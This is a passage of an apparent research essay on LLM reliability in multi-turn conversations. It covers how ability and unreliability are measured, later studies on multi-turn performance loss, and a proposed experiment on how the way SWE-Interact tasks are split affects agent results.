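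The best-known conclusion of "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" is that models lose little ability in conversation but become much less reliable. The paper defines ability as the 90th percentile of scores over ten runs of each conversation, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, so a model that drops from passing all ten runs to passing five still has a 90th percentile of 100, and the entire loss appears as unreliability.

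Later studies confirm the effect but show that it isn't inevitable. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found an average loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models, yet GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the loss in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap in small open models by training them on their own single-message behaviour. The evidence is less encouraging for agents with tools, since *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* found large losses in software tasks even though the longer conversations allowed more tool calls in total.

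These studies suggest that SWE-Interact and FeatureLoop may get different results because they split up the work differently. FeatureLoop divides a task into stages that the agent can finish, which may help. Splitting one requirement into hints may hurt because the agent starts with too little information. The first question about the snowball fight has no correct answer yet, and a vague opening in SWE-Interact can likewise lead the agent to build on guesses.

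An evaluator could test this on SWE-Interact's tasks by dividing each original statement twice, once into parts that the agent can build separately and once into fragments that make sense only together. Both versions would use the original wording, the same number of messages and no failure reports. If the agent did better with the buildable parts than with the whole statement in one message, and worse with the fragments, the way the user divides the task would explain much of the conflict. If the agent did equally well in all three cases, the likelier causes would be the simulated user's retelling and the procedure around it.
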